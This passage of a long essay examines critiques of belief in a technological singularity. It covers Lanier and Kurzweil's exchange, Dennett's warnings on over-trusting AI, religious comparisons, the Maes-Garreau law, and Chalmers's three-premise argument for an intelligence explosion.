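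This is a good reason not to assume that faster chips will solve every problem. It is weaker evidence that belief in the singularity discourages critical thought, because Lanier names no researcher who neglected a problem while waiting for faster chips. He also gives other causes for bad software that would affect even programmers who had never heard of the singularity, including the cost of planning ahead and the difficulty of fitting new code to old.

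### Who is responsible

Lanier, too, expected huge and sudden technological changes. Unlike the people he criticised, he held that particular people who do particular things will be responsible for whatever happens. He concluded that "there is no difference between machine autonomy and the abdication of human responsibility", and said that treating technology as autonomous is a self-fulfilling prophecy.

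Suppose a bank refuses a loan and tells the customer that the computer decided. Someone at the bank chose the program, someone else chose the data, and a third person set the minimum score for approval. If the customer accepts the bank's explanation, none of these people has to defend their choices, and the bank has less reason to correct them. The prophecy is self-fulfilling because people who think nobody is in control do not try to take control.

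But "no difference" is too strong. Even makers who took reasonable care could build a machine that acts in ways they did not choose and can no longer stop. They would still be responsible for building it, but they would have lost control of it, and calling that an abdication would not help anyone regain control. Lanier could set that possibility aside because he expected software to stay mediocre. He predicted that computers would not become superintelligent engineers if the next fifty years of software resembled the last fifty. Programs that write other programs have since made his assumption much less safe.

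Lanier's practical argument doesn't depend on the forecast, however. He says a sophisticated reader should take it as a case for the "pragmatic advantage" of not believing in AI, since believers are more likely to put up with bad software. That could be true even if a superintelligence arrived when predicted.

Lanier is less careful about Turing. He wonders whether Turing, during the hormone treatment the state imposed on him for his homosexuality, argued for machine sentience to escape sexuality and mortality. But Turing proposed his test in 1950, before the treatment began, and judging his claim by his motives would in any case be the genetic fallacy. Lanier also imagines a "circle of empathy" that each person draws around the beings who deserve moral consideration, and he leaves computers outside his. He offers practical, aesthetic and political reasons, but admits that the choice ultimately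 rests on faith.

### What the replies answered

Edge published responses from more than a dozen people, including the physicist Freeman Dyson, the novelist Bruce Sterling and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Dennett's response was curt, and Du Pasquier quotes him as telling Lanier to "grow up and do some real criticism, worth responding to".

Some of the warmest responses came from the Extropians mailing list, where enthusiasts discussed using technology to surpass human limits. Fabulich (2000) called the essay "a fantastically good piece of work". Sandberg (2000) was less impressed overall, but agreed that there was a lot of "badly thought out fluff" about technological salvation and admitted to writing some of it. Two mailing-list posts cannot represent believers in general, but Sandberg's admission does not fit the charge of dogmatism.

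Others thought Lanier had insulted his opponents instead of refuting them. In *Jaron Lanier Takes On "Cybernetic Totalists"*, an editor at the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, offered what he admitted was an uncharitable summary: "I am right and virtuous, and you are all evil and deluded." The summary is unfair to the passages on software, but it fits the speculation about Turing.

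Kurzweil wrote the longest reply. In July 2001, his website republished excerpts from the manifesto with a link to his answer. In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) says that many of Lanier's arguments are really a collection of anecdotes and engineering frustrations. He also corrects the date of the singularity to perhaps 2040 or 2050.

Kurzweil offers strong counterexamples to Lanier's claim that good complex software is "essentially impossible". Programs that land aircraft and monitor patients in intensive care are complex and seldom fail. In 1985, a speech-recognition program with a 1,000-word vocabulary and poor accuracy cost $5,000. By 2001, a far more accurate one with a 100,000-word vocabulary cost $50.

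Kurzweil's own estimates, though, partly support Lanier's complaint that software lags far behind hardware. He thinks that programmers' productivity doubles about every six years, while the computing power that a given sum buys doubles about every year. Over thirty years, that makes programmers 32 times as productive and computing about a billion times cheaper. Kurzweil objected that Lanier had ignored his plan to copy the brain's methods.

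He also offers a different explanation of why people tolerate slow programs. Users could have instant responses, he says, if they were willing to freeze their software's features, but they keep asking for more. On this account, they accept delays in exchange for something they want and have no illusions about the machine. That may well explain a sluggish keyboard, but it doesn't explain features that users hated and could not remove, or borrowers who take out loans to meet a program's criteria.

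Kurzweil does not answer Lanier's point about the reversed Turing test. When Lanier wrote that "we have caused the Turing test to be passed", he meant that people let machines pass every day by lowering their own standards. Kurzweil treats the remark as a mistake about the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for conversational programs, and replies that no machine has passed the full test. But Lanier had himself said that nobody had yet won the main prize.

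The exchange over consciousness doesn't settle the practical argument either. Kurzweil repeats Brooks's description of Lanier as "a closet Searlean", after John Searle, the philosopher who argued that running a program is not enough for understanding. Kurzweil also asks whether Lanier would put neurons inside the circle of empathy, given that computers can already imitate clusters of them. That is a hard question for Lanier, but a person could believe that machines will one day be conscious and still refuse to borrow money to please a credit-rating program.

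Kurzweil and Lanier sound closer on responsibility than they are. Kurzweil writes that the story of the century "has not yet been written" and that no particular version of it is inevitable, although he thinks exponential progress will continue. He expects Lanier to agree that "our destiny is in our hands", but he counts technology among "our hands". Lanier wanted to know which people are responsible for what a machine does, and Kurzweil's definition leaves that question unanswered.

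### Bad data and bad politics

Lanier repeated the argument in later work. In *Digital Maoism*, a 2006 essay, he warned that people who treat the internet as an entity with something to say devalue the people who wrote its contents and make idiots of themselves. The Fortnightly Review's *The Wonders of Man in the Age of Simulations* (2010) describes his book *You Are Not a Gadget* as a protest against old friends who, he thought, valued the network above the people in it.

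Around the time of his 2013 book *Who Owns the Future?*, Lanier said that embracing the singularity would be "a celebration of bad data and bad politics". He believed in human agency because people could then have an economy in which they earn their own way. He said that a society that plays down agency is, in practice, denying people influence and dignity.

In *The Myth Of AI*, a later conversation on Edge, Lanier gives an example that helps explain the phrase. Translation programs learn from the work of human translators. If people credit the translations to an AI, they overlook the translators, and the money goes to whoever owns the computers. The data are bad because they leave out the people who did the work, and the politics are bad because those people then have no claim to payment.

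This complaint is more specific than the one about responsibility, and economists could examine it by tracing who supplies the data and who is paid. But it concerns giving today's programs too much credit. Someone who expects a singularity in 2045 could campaign for translators' royalties now, and someone who thinks the singularity is nonsense could refuse to pay them. To link this complaint to belief in a singularity, Lanier would have to show that believers are less willing than other people to recognise the human work inside a program.

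### Dennett's warning

Dennett, who had told Lanier to grow up, later issued a similar warning. In a 2017 interview he called the singularity "preposterous" and said it distracts people from more pressing problems. He thought people were bound to become "hyper-dependent" on AI tools, and that one danger was that "we will give them more authority than they warrant". According to KERA News (2017), he said in a radio interview that the risk of a takeover was real but that people had misunderstood it. He did not rule out superintelligent agents in principle but, according to Philosophy Break, thought building them would be vastly harder than "the cheerleaders" had made out.

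Dennett (2015) had already argued in *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* that handing a task to a machine usually makes sense at the time, but that after enough of these decisions people may find they have given up control of important matters to programs that understand nothing. A calculator is better than a pencil, and satellite navigation tracks a driver's position better than the driver does. If a diagnostic program proves more reliable than any doctor, a doctor who overrules it risks a malpractice suit.

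Dennett sees no harm in this as long as people maintain their own skills and don't deceive themselves about what the programs understand. Avoiding that self-deception is difficult because people readily credit machines with understanding, as they did with Eliza, an early conversational program by Joseph Weizenbaum.

Lanier thought people deferred to bad software because they believed in AI, whereas Dennett thinks they defer to software because it works well, and then trust it with tasks it cannot do. Someone who had never heard of the singularity could make that mistake, so on Dennett's account believing in it is at most a distraction from the problem and need not be its cause.

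A tool also warrants more authority as it improves. Dennett was writing about "clueless machines", and trust that would have been foolish in 2015 may be reasonable for a better system. Researchers therefore need to distinguish between deferring to a machine when it is right and when it is wrong.

### Measurements of trust

The nearest evidence on the first half of the argument comes from a survey, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025). Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research questioned 319 office workers and other professionals who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The participants described 936 real tasks and said, for each one, whether they had thought critically about it, how much effort this took, and how confident they were in the AI and in themselves.

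People who were more confident that the AI could do a task were less likely to report thinking critically about it, while those more confident in their own ability were more likely to. Lanier and Dennett would predict this pattern, but it has innocent explanations too. A worker may trust the AI with easy tasks that need little thought, and checking less is sensible when a tool seldom fails. The researchers also relied on people's reports of their own thinking, which may be inaccurate.

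Shaw and Nave ran a stronger test at the University of Pennsylvania. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), they gave 1,372 people, across three experiments, puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give either the right answer or a wrong one, chosen at random. In the first experiment, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by 15 points when it was wrong, compared with working without it. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done did not remove the effect.

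Because the chatbot's wrong answers occurred at random, they must have caused the drop in accuracy. Participants who trusted AI more also deferred to it more, but the researchers did not assign trust at random, so some other trait might explain both. Short puzzles also carry lower stakes than a diagnosis or a loan.

A study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) bears on Dennett's worry about skills wasting away. It looked at doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of cases before AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. Other changes over the same months, such as a different mix of patients, could explain some of the fall.

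All three studies concern trust in or reliance on tools. None of the researchers asked whether participants believed in a singularity, so the results can't show that the belief makes anyone less critical. A person may trust a chatbot with a spreadsheet while thinking the singularity absurd, and someone who expects superintelligence within ten years may check every line a chatbot writes because AI frightens her.

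To test Lanier's argument, researchers could measure people's belief in a singularity, then randomly assign them to read either a persuasive case for a near one or an equally absorbing article on another subject. Everyone would then work with an AI system that sometimes makes mistakes. If Lanier is right, people persuaded by the case would miss more of the mistakes, tolerate worse software and blame its makers less when it failed. The researchers would need separate texts for a hopeful singularity and a dangerous one, since the two might have opposite effects. They would also have to include managers who choose software for other people, because Lanier's examples suggest that these managers' beliefs matter most.

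## The comparison with religion and the tests of it

Many critics of the singularity say that belief in it is religious and treat that as a reason to distrust it, without discussing its predicted dates or software. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering institute's main magazine with readers around the world, brought the comparison to a wide audience in June 2008 with a special report on the singularity.

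### The 2008 special report

In his article for the report, the science writer John Horgan called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision". He found the yearning for transcendence understandable in a species that faces terrorism, poverty and climate change, but he wanted engineers and scientists to work on those problems instead of "indulging in escapist, pseudoscientific fantasies like the Singularity". He repeated that sentence and stood by it in *The Singularity Cult* (2025).

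Horgan makes two complaints. Calling the singularity "escapist" is a version of the complacency charge, which concerns what believers neglect. Calling it "pseudoscientific" is a claim about evidence, and here he relied on neuroscience. He argued that because nobody knows how brains produce minds, nobody should expect to copy a mind into a machine soon. That argument does not depend on the comparison with religion.

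In *Waiting for the Rapture*, his introduction to the IEEE Spectrum report, Glenn Zorpette asked why a mere journalist should question Kurzweil's conclusion that some people now alive will live indefinitely, and answered, "Because we all know it's wrong." He then gave better reasons, including believers' poor grasp of neuroscience and their habit of choosing dates early enough to save themselves. But appealing to what everyone knows is an odd way to accuse others of dogma, and the same article complains that the singularity debate is "too rarely a real argument".

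Zorpette also conceded more than his tone suggests. He described the brain as a very powerful and very odd computer, and thought engineers would eventually re-create its functions in a machine. He rejected the timetable and the promise of eternal life, though he acknowledged that some versions of the singularity don't include that promise.

The psychologist Steven Pinker made a different objection in the same issue, writing that he did not see "the slightest reason" to believe in a coming singularity. He said that being able to picture a future is no evidence that it is likely, and listed domed cities, jet-pack commuting and nuclear-powered cars, which futurists had promised in his childhood and nobody had delivered. He added that processing power is not "pixie dust" that solves every problem. Examples of fantasies that did come true, such as video calls, would only confirm his point that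 imagination is a poor guide either way. Because his objection does not depend on believers' motives, they can answer it only with evidence.

Horgan credited the novelist Ken MacLeod with the phrase "the rapture for nerds", though MacLeod has denied inventing it. Many American evangelicals believe that at the Rapture, Christ will lift believers to heaven and leave everyone else behind. MacLeod used the phrase in his 1998 novel *The Cassini Division*, and Shalizi borrowed it for the title of an admiring review, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*.

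In MacLeod's novel the nerds are right and their rapture happens, though people usually quote the phrase to mock the singularity. The economist Robin Hanson read the book as one of the people it satirised. In *MacLeod's Cassini Division*, a post to a mailing list, Hanson (2000) wrote that "people like us are clearly the bad guys" and that it was interesting to learn what their worst crimes were from MacLeod's point of view.

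### Apocalyptic AI

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, worked the joke out in detail. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, examined the popular books of Kurzweil and Hans Moravec and compared them with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, such as the Book of Revelation. He found the same four features in both:

1. The world is divided in two. The ancient writers set good against evil, while Moravec and Kurzweil set the mind, which they value, against the body, which holds it back.
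2. People are alienated from the world as it is. In the ancient texts the good suffer under evil powers. In the modern ones people learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades.
3. A new world is about to replace this one. God's kingdom becomes a cyberspace full of vastly intelligent minds.
4. People will need purified bodies to live there. Angelic bodies become machine or virtual ones, and Moravec and Kurzweil even expect computers to bring back the dead by simulating them.

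Geraci adds that both groups think the outcome is settled in advance, by God's plan or by the course of evolution. This comparison puts in religious terms the charge that believers treat the singularity as inevitable.

The comparison fits some believers much better than others. Geraci himself notes that the engineer Kevin Warwick expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. I. J. Good's 1965 argument has none of the four features, since Good claimed only that machines able to design better machines would keep doing so. Vinge's version differs because he said that nobody can know what follows the singularity, whereas an apocalypse, in the original sense of the word, is an unveiling in which a prophet learns how history ends. Broderick (2012), a novelist who has written a book about the singularity, wondered whether it might be "neither Apocalypse nor Parousia but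 some secular mix of both" (the Parousia is Christ's second coming). Beyond it he saw only "opacity".

Geraci writes that these beliefs not only resemble religious ones but result from the apocalyptic ideas that pervade Western culture, and he offers Japan as a contrast. When Japanese factories first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them. Geraci thinks a tradition that finds the sacred in manufactured objects helped people welcome robots without any promise of escape from the body. The contrast is suggestive, but Japan and the United States differ in many ways besides religion, and Geraci agrees that scholars need far more data.

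He has more evidence that the ideas spread. In a survey he ran through robotics websites, 30 per cent of hobbyists had read at least one of the books he calls apocalyptic. A committee of the American Congress cited Kurzweil and discussed the singularity in a 2007 report on nanotechnology. More than 1,200 people applied for the first 40 places at Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped to found in California. But people can read a book without believing it, and when Geraci visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed the subject before. He also counts the IEEE Spectrum report as further proof of the movement's significance, although by his own account most of its contributors thought the singularity was far off or impossible. The report shows that engineers were paying attention to the idea without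 necessarily accepting it.

Geraci does not say the forecasts are false. He thinks the religious content of these books deserves public debate because it affects which research governments pay for, "whether or not they are plausible".

### Prophecy with a date

The theologian Ronald Cole-Turner compared Kurzweil with modern preachers rather than ancient prophets. *The Singularity and the Rapture* (Cole-Turner, 2012) gives most space to Hal Lindsey, whose 1970 bestseller set out a timetable for the end of the world. In the Gospel of Matthew, Jesus says that "this generation" will not pass away until the events he foretells have happened. Lindsey took this to mean the generation that saw the founding of Israel in 1948, and concluded that the events could all have happened "within 40 years or so".

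Both men describe the future in stages. Lindsey expects the Rapture, seven years of tribulation, a thousand years of Christ's rule, and finally a new heaven and earth. Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs and puts the singularity at the end of the fifth, after which intelligence spreads through all matter. Cole-Turner also stresses that the two outlooks are profoundly different. Lindsey relies on God to act, whereas Kurzweil relies on a feedback process in technology whose speed anyone can measure.

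Lindsey also claimed a track record. He said that people should judge any prophecy by whether it comes true, and that since the biblical prophecies about Jesus had come true in detail, readers could trust the rest. This form of argument is reasonable if someone independent checks the predictions. Lindsey matched old texts to events he already knew about, whereas Kurzweil recorded his predictions beforehand and outsiders graded them much more harshly than he did.

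Cole-Turner says that when a predicted date passes, people lose confidence in the specific prediction but often keep the wider faith and revise the details. The first Christians expected the dead to rise within a few decades, and later generations adjusted their beliefs as history went on. He sees a similar adjustment among American evangelicals between Lindsey and the pastor Rick Warren, who calls speculation about the timing of Christ's return "futile". Warren's view is safer because it sets no date that could prove it wrong.

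In this comparison, Kurzweil resembles Lindsey, who took the greater risk. If 2045 passes without a singularity and believers say that the date never mattered, they will have adopted Warren's position, and the charge of dogmatism will be much stronger.

### From shape to truth

Critics who compare the singularity to a religion often conflate three claims: that the story is structured like a religious one, that its believers are motivated by fear of death, and that the belief is therefore unfounded. Geraci and Cole-Turner support the first claim, at least for Kurzweil and Moravec, but neither infers that the belief is unfounded.

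The novelist Charles Stross comes closer to doing so. In a talk published as *dude you broke the future* (2018), he said that "if it looks like a religion it's probably a religion" and, as an atheist, washed his hands of the singularity as a way to explain the future. He also gave a reason that has nothing to do with religion. He saw little evidence that human-like, self-directed AI was on its way, and thought that engineers were building tools no more like human intelligence than a Boeing 737 is like a seagull. That is an argument about machines, and it can succeed or fail as one. (It may not prove what he wants, since a Boeing 737 carries far more than a seagull and flies much faster.)

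A belief that resembles a religious one can still be true. Lindsey took the Bible's "fire and brimstone" to mean nuclear weapons. In 1970, the fear that fire might fall from the sky and destroy civilisation in an afternoon resembled a belief in the apocalypse, but the missiles were real. Rejecting a belief because it comes from a fear of death would be the genetic fallacy, since a frightened person may still have a good argument, even for a very old kind of story.

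Religious history can still give a reason for caution. People in many generations have expected the world to be transformed within their lifetimes, and they have been wrong often enough that a new forecast of this kind deserves a low probability before anyone looks at the arguments for it. How low depends on which earlier forecasts it is compared with. Prophecies of the last days have failed every time so far, but some forecasts of revolutionary machines, such as aircraft, came true. A critic who compares the singularity only with the prophecies has assumed that it belongs with them, which is the point in dispute.

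The comparison also suggests where to look for uncritical belief. In *Singular Simplicity*, part of the IEEE Spectrum report, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) wrote that the singularity's "bold incredibility pushes aside incredulity". He seems to mean that a big enough claim can make ordinary doubts feel petty. Someone who has accepted that machines will abolish death may not ask who will test the drugs. Readers can check a particular believer's writing for this without deciding whether the singularity is a religion.

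In *Future of AI 5*, the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence says that people should be free to believe in the singularity, just as they are free to hold a religion. He objects when the belief makes them neglect their practical duties, so that life becomes "a prelude to afterlife". He describes the singularity as a day of judgment with two possible outcomes, a heaven of uploaded minds and a hell of killer robots. His objection also applies to believers who fear the singularity, because he thinks both prospects draw attention away from dull subjects such as who controls patients' data.

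### Kelly's five assumptions and Floridi's two faiths

Kevin Kelly, who had criticised Kurzweil's milestone chart, reasoned in the opposite direction, from a lack of evidence to the comparison with religion. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) listed five assumptions behind the fear that a superhuman AI will soon take over. He said that none had any supporting evidence, which made the idea "more akin to a religious belief". The first two columns below give his assumptions and replies, and the last compares each assumption with Good's argument.

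| Assumption | Kelly's reply | Does an intelligence explosion need it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than people at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless | No, as long as machines keep getting better at designing machines |
| People will build a general-purpose intelligence like their own | Human minds are specialised, and AIs will be too | Partly, since a machine needs every skill that designing its successor takes |
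| Silicon can hold human intelligence | Cost will limit how closely machines copy human thought | No, because a very unhuman mind would do |
| Intelligence can grow without limit | No dimension of intelligence is infinite | No, but the limit must be well above human level |
| A superintelligence could solve most problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress | Partly, since slow experiments and factories could also slow the machines' own improvement |

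Kelly's objections therefore weaken the prediction of a paradise more than the prediction of an intelligence explosion. His best objection is to what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. Cells take time to age, so even a brilliant researcher has to wait to find out whether a drug slows ageing. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about particles. Computer simulations help, but they run faster than reality only because they leave things out, so researchers still have to check them against real processes, which takes as long as those processes do. This is a good argument against expecting a superintelligence to cure every disease within weeks.

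Kelly's complaint about exponential growth was fair when he made it. He asked many AI experts for evidence that machine intelligence was doubling at regular intervals, and they told him they had no way of measuring it. Kurzweil replied that AI advances level by level, and that each new level takes exponentially more computing and more complex algorithms. Kelly pointed out that this means effort grows exponentially while results rise steadily, which is almost the reverse of an intelligence explosion. Researchers have since published measures of AI performance that do show regular doublings, so critics who repeat his objection now need to address them.

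An assumption is not religious just because it lacks evidence. People also hold unsupported beliefs about house prices and football teams, and those beliefs involve no hope of salvation. Kelly's argument would be just as strong without the word "religious", and philosophers who accuse believers of fideism still have to show that the believers' arguments fail.

In a 2015 article, the philosopher Luciano Floridi applied the comparison with religion to sceptics as well, describing two opposed faiths. Singularitarians believe that a machine superintelligence is coming and may dominate humanity, while "AItheists", as he called them, are certain that no machine will ever really think. Floridi thought both groups were mistaken and that their quarrel distracted people from what ordinary, unintelligent technology was doing to them. Lawrence, who read Floridi's article after writing his own, unintentionally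 gave an example of unbelief turning preachy. He had once joined the British Humanist Association, whose views he broadly shared, but its welcome pack put him off with its "pious narrative", as he called it.

Floridi is right that a claim of "never" needs as much support as a claim of "soon". It arguably needs more, because saying that no machine will ever think rules out every possible design. But many sceptics say only that they have seen no good evidence so far, so they belong to neither of the churches Floridi describes. His own position is close to theirs. He has since written that true AI is logically possible but "utterly implausible".

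### Do forecasters save themselves?

The claim that fear of death motivates believers can be tested against the dates they predict. If people believe in the singularity because they want it to rescue them, they should expect it shortly before they would otherwise die. Zorpette suspected this, writing that a conscious computer 400 years from now is no comfort to someone obsessed with dying, who wants it within 25 years at most.

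Kelly had named this pattern the Maes-Garreau law in 2007, after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. For a talk in 1993, Maes listed people who had publicly predicted that they would one day copy their minds into computers, and compared their predicted dates with the years they would turn seventy. Her colleague Rodney Brooks recalled that the years matched in every case. Maes never published the figures, so nobody can check how many people she included or how closely the dates agreed.

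The best-known forecasters fit the law only loosely. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built by the end of the twentieth century, and he turned 84 in its last weeks. Vinge's latest date was 2030, when he would have been 85 for most of the year, but he died in 2024. Kurzweil expects human-level AI in 2029, when he will be 81 for most of the year, and the singularity in 2045, when he will be 97. His predictions can be used to confirm the law or refute it, depending on which date is chosen.

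The pattern can also appear without any fear of death. Most people who publish predictions of human-level AI are between 30 and 60. If they all say it is about twenty years away, whatever their age, the predicted dates will fall when most of them are between 50 and 80, and nearly all of them will seem to have predicted that AI will arrive in time to save them. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to compare young forecasters with old ones. If forecasters want to be rescued and expect to live to 80, those aged 30 can predict a date up to fifty years away, but those aged 70 can predict one at most ten years away. If forecasters say "twenty years" out of habit, their answers will not vary with age.

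Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala ran this kind of test in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They used 257 predictions about AI collected by the Singularity Institute, the earliest from 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of the 95 to a single year and measured how far it fell from the end of the forecaster's expected life. If the law held, the dates should have clustered just before that point, but they were spread widely on both sides of it. Many of the predictions did, however, put human-level AI fifteen to twenty-five years after the forecaster was writing.

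Armstrong and Sotala also reported, mistakenly, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, noticed that their published data did not record who was an expert. They had misread a column about how each forecaster arrived at a date, and they acknowledged the mistake. When AI Impacts compared the groups properly, it found that AGI researchers gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. AGI researchers may know more, or people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to work on it.

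This correction does not affect the test of the Maes-Garreau law, which used forecasters' ages, not their expertise. AI Impacts tested the law separately and concluded that it probably does not hold for human-level AI, because forecasters' ages were almost unrelated to how long they expected to wait for it.

So the best available data count against the idea that forecasters predict AI will arrive just in time to save them. The data do not rule out wishful thinking among believers in general. Maes had asked about copying minds into computers, a more personal hope than human-level AI, and a forecaster could give a sober date for AI but a wildly optimistic one for a cure for ageing. The clustering at about twenty years also counts against the forecasters. Forecasts that kept placing AI about twenty years away from 1950 to 2012 suggest that people were choosing dates close enough to be exciting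 and far enough off that nobody would soon hold them to their predictions.

### Believers' replies and Horgan's second look

Kurzweil denies that his view is a substitute for religion. In *The Singularity Is Near* he admitted apparent similarities between the two, but said he began studying technology trends to time his inventions. Geraci points out that Kurzweil has also called this work a "spiritual quest" and written about the need for a new religion. Both accounts could be true, since a person may reach a conclusion by studying trends and then find that it also satisfies a spiritual longing.

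Other believers worry that the comparison will put people off. Cannon (2011) reports in *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology* that Matthew Bailey, a writer for H+ Magazine, insisted that the singularity is "NOT a religion" and feared that people would take it less seriously if its supporters treated it as one. His fear had some basis, since religious-sounding promises may make sceptics stop listening before they hear the arguments. The science writer Carl Zimmer, who attended the Singularity Summit in New York as a sceptic and described it in Scientific American, admitted that an idea with promises of a "technorapture" seemed "tailor-made to bring out the worst in people like me".

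Lincoln Cannon accepts the religious approach. He was president of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, whose members combine their faith with the hope of using technology to surpass human limits. He agreed with Bailey that many people, religious and secular, have a blind and fatalistic faith that the singularity will turn out well, and said that he speaks against it. But he thought it was just as religious to have practical faith, meaning trust that people can and should work for a good outcome by reducing the risks, in proportion to how much they know and how much they can change. He also said that for people who feel the weight of religion, nothing is more motivating.

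Cannon's distinction is a problem for critics who use "religious" to mean "uncritical". By his account, a devout believer can still campaign for safety measures, and an atheist can wait passively for the singularity. Cannon said that whether he was a singularitarian himself depended on the definition. His example shows that a religious attitude to the future need not be passive, though one blogger's views don't show how most religious transhumanists think.

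Horgan remains unpersuaded. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he said that smart people who believe preposterous things constantly astonish him. His two examples were Yudkowsky and the geneticist Francis Collins, who believes that Jesus rose from the dead. The examples are less alike than he suggests, because Collins believes in a miracle, which by definition breaks the ordinary course of nature, while a machine more intelligent than people would break no known law of physics.

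In 2008 Horgan debated Kurzweil at the Singularity Summit in San Jose as, in his words, the "token skeptic". He reminded the audience how little progress scientists had made against cancer and schizophrenia, and got a laugh by describing a drug trip in which he became a god-like cosmic computer and didn't enjoy it. By 2025 he no longer found the "cult" funny. ChatGPT had surprised him, and some of the richest men in the world now believed in a version of the singularity and had allied themselves with President Trump.

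Horgan had changed his mind much more about the idea's importance than about its merits. He still wrote that there had been "no breakthroughs" against cancer or mental illness since 2008. That is hard to defend for cancer. Checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that free the immune system to attack tumours, reached American patients from 2011 and have added years to the lives of some people with advanced melanoma who would previously have died within months. Horgan could reply that most patients with advanced cancer still die of it. But he never said in advance what would count as a breakthrough, and critics make the same kind of complaint about believers who never say what would count as failure.

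Horgan's better example of escapism was a clip of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, answering a question about climate change. He took it from a talk by the astrophysicist Adam Becker, who has written a book attacking such beliefs. Altman said that once people have a really powerful superintelligence, dealing with climate change "will not be particularly difficult". Horgan objected that the data centres behind AI use huge amounts of energy and water, which makes the problem worse in the meantime. Kelly's point about thinkism applies here too. A superintelligence might design a much cheaper way to take carbon dioxide out of the air, but people would still have to build the plants, pay for them and agree on where to put them.

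## Philosophers on whether belief in the singularity has grounds

A critic who says that people accept the singularity on faith has to show that they lack a serious argument for it. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, published an argument for the singularity. He numbered his premises so that opponents would have to say which one they rejected and what followed from rejecting it.

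### Three premises

By "AI" Chalmers means a machine at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises and a conclusion, and he qualifies each of them with the words "absent defeaters":

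1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so he claims much less than Kurzweil does. He wrote that human-level AI within thirty years would surprise him, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100. He uses "defeater" to mean anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop.

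Chalmers gives two arguments that AI will come. One is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that the simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who can plan ahead should manage it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a weakness in the argument from evolution. Intelligent life may evolve only with extraordinary luck, but observers exist only on planets where it did evolve, so our existence does not show that the process is easy. In a 2012 reply to his commentators, Chalmers agreed that because of such doubts, this argument should have a secondary role.

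To get from AI to AI+, Chalmers assumes that engineers will have built AI by an "extendible" method, meaning one that they can easily improve. Programming is extendible, because programmers can improve almost any program. He points out that ordinary reproduction also creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation is not extendible either, because a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. His main argument for AI therefore relies on a method that does not lead directly to AI+. He replies that simulated brains running on fast hardware would help researchers find a method that does.

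The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's intelligence explosion. Chalmers supposes that the first AI+ exceeds its designer's intelligence by a certain amount, and that each machine can design another that exceeds its own by at least as much. The series eventually reaches AI++. The argument works only if what he calls the proportionality thesis is true, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

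### What depends on the size of the gains

Suppose a machine scores 100 on an intelligence scale and designs a successor that scores 120. The table shows how the scores develop if later gains shrink, stay the same or grow.

| Generations | Each gain is half the last | Gains stay equal | Each gain is 1.2 times the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 130 | 140 | 144 |
| 5 | 139 | 200 | 249 |
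| 10 | just under 140 | 300 | 619 |
| 20 | just under 140 | 500 | 3,834 |

If intelligence starts at 100, the first gain is 20, and each later gain is half the one before, no machine ever passes 140. If each gain is instead 1.2 times the last, every machine is 20 per cent more intelligent than its designer. If superintelligence is defined as a hundred times the starting level, machines reach it in 26 generations when the gains grow at that rate, in 495 when the gains stay equal, and never when they halve.

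Chalmers uses both patterns that reach superintelligence. In his main argument, each machine exceeds the last by a fixed difference, and in a more formal version, by a fixed ratio. He also describes how the argument could fail if a 10 per cent increase in intelligence led to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The machines would then end up about 21 per cent above where they started, which would be useful but would not be an intelligence explosion.

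He calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he defends the proportionality thesis in only a few sentences. He says a 10 per cent increase in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs that make the next increase larger. As evidence, he says the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average human was relatively small, but Turing designed a computer and the average human would have designed nothing of importance.

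Chalmers also argues that even if the gains do shrink, machines could become faster without becoming cleverer. If processor speed doubles for every two years that the designers work, and the designers run on the new processors, the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. These periods add up to four years, though the laws of physics would stop the process before it reached infinite speed. In his reply, Chalmers imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. He thinks such a being would be at least as far above people as people are above dogs, even if its methods were no cleverer than human ones.

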